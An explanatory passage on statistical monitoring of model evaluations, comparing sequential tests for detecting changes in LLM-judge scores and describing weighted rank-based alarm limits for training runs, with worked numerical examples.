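On the same judge scores, a z-test repeated over a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of assistant answers. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated limit kept false alarms to 8% but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of streams. The e-process detected every switch on that dataset when it had 200 graded answers and one was re-scored after every five items, but only 7% of switches when it had 50 and one was re-scored after every twenty.

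A harsher scoring prompt was a more demanding test because it also lowered the product's scores. With the widest window, the method returned the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. The abstract reports 240 of 240 for summaries, which doesn't match the counts in the paper. In half of these streams the product had also become worse, and Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict. A team that receives this verdict therefore still has to re-test the product after fixing the judge.

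A training team could apply the same idea by having the judge re-score saved answers from an early checkpoint. Li's results also favour testing each ability separately. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a test on the pooled scores never detected it. Testing 30 combinations of topic and criterion separately raises the required wealth from 10 to 300, which slows detection, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the required wealth.

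### Reweighting a panel that differs in a known way

Sometimes a team has enough completed runs but in the wrong mixture. Tibshirani and colleagues extended the rank method to this case by giving each run a weight. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the probability of run i's settings among future runs, divided by their probability among panel runs. Each run's share of the total is

p<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub> + w<sub>new</sub>)

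The limit is the lowest panel value for which the runs above it and the new run together carry at most α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank method.

Suppose a panel of 60 healthy runs came from a random sweep in which 80% of runs (48) used a low learning rate and 20% (12) used a high one. Healthy runs in the next sweep will be split equally between the two rates, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a low rate and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a high one. A new run with a high rate has 4% of the total weight, so a 5% false-alarm target is still possible. But the unequal weights make the panel only as informative as about 38 equally weighted runs, by the usual formula (Σw<sub>i</sub>)²/Σw<sub>i</sub>².

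If all future runs use the high rate, the low-rate runs get a weight of zero, which leaves 12 relevant runs in the panel. The new run's share of the total weight is then 1/13, or 7.7%. Because this exceeds 5%, no finite limit can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

The guarantee again holds on average over panels, and it requires known weights. It also requires that runs with the same settings behave the same way in the panel and in future, so that only the mix of settings changes. Both conditions are plausible for a randomized sweep. They are much harder to meet when engineers choose each configuration after seeing the last result, because the settings then have no known probabilities. If the new model is larger than every model in the panel, no panel run has the right size, so every panel run has zero weight and the method gives no finite limit.
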